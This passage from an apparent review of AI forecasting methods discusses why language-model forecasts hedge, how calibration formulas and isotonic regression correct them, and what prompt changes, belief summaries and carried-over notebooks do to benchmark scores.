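The AIA Forecaster technical report attributes the forecaster's caution to the training that makes chatbots agreeable to users. Its examples show hedging, as when the model lowered a forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks. But averaging also makes forecasts too cautious when the forecasters, whether people or models, have different evidence. The best log-odds multiplier for the superforecasters' median forecasts was 1.72, almost exactly √3, compared with 2.27 for the AIA Forecaster on the same questions. Some of the caution that the formula corrects may therefore come from combining forecasts. Comparing the best multiplier for single runs with the one for the combined forecasts would show how much.

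Constants fitted on one set of questions do not always carry over to another. Fitting the formula to an older data set improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1104, a little over half the improvement achieved with √3. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method that can fit any rising curve, scored 0.1097 when fitted to the benchmark it was tested on and 0.1134 when fitted to the older data.

### Changing the prompt

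Prompt changes are the easiest remedy to try and have the least evidence behind them. Alur and colleagues tried to stop the hedging with simple prompt changes, which were largely ineffective. Levy used an evolutionary program that repeatedly altered prompts and kept the best, but it barely affected the forecasts. Neither published a detailed comparison, so a small effect on bias or noise could have gone unnoticed.

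Changing the working procedure has improved forecasts more than changing the wording. In Murphy's method, the model updates a written summary of its beliefs as it searches. In the tests for *AlphaBet*, this method improved the untrained GLM-4.5-Air from 0.731 to 0.671, more than half the gain from training on the same events. On the second benchmark, its gain was about a quarter of the gain from training. Murphy normally combines five runs, so if the comparison did the same, some of the gain comes from reduced sampling noise.

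Carrying notes from one forecast date to the next is less useful. In *Forecast-Dojo*, keeping a notebook cut the cost of research by a median of 24% but improved the Brier score of only six of the 12 models. The trained model in *AlphaBet* did slightly worse with a notebook than without one. Its training rewarded each date's forecast separately, so it was not rewarded for writing notes that would help later.
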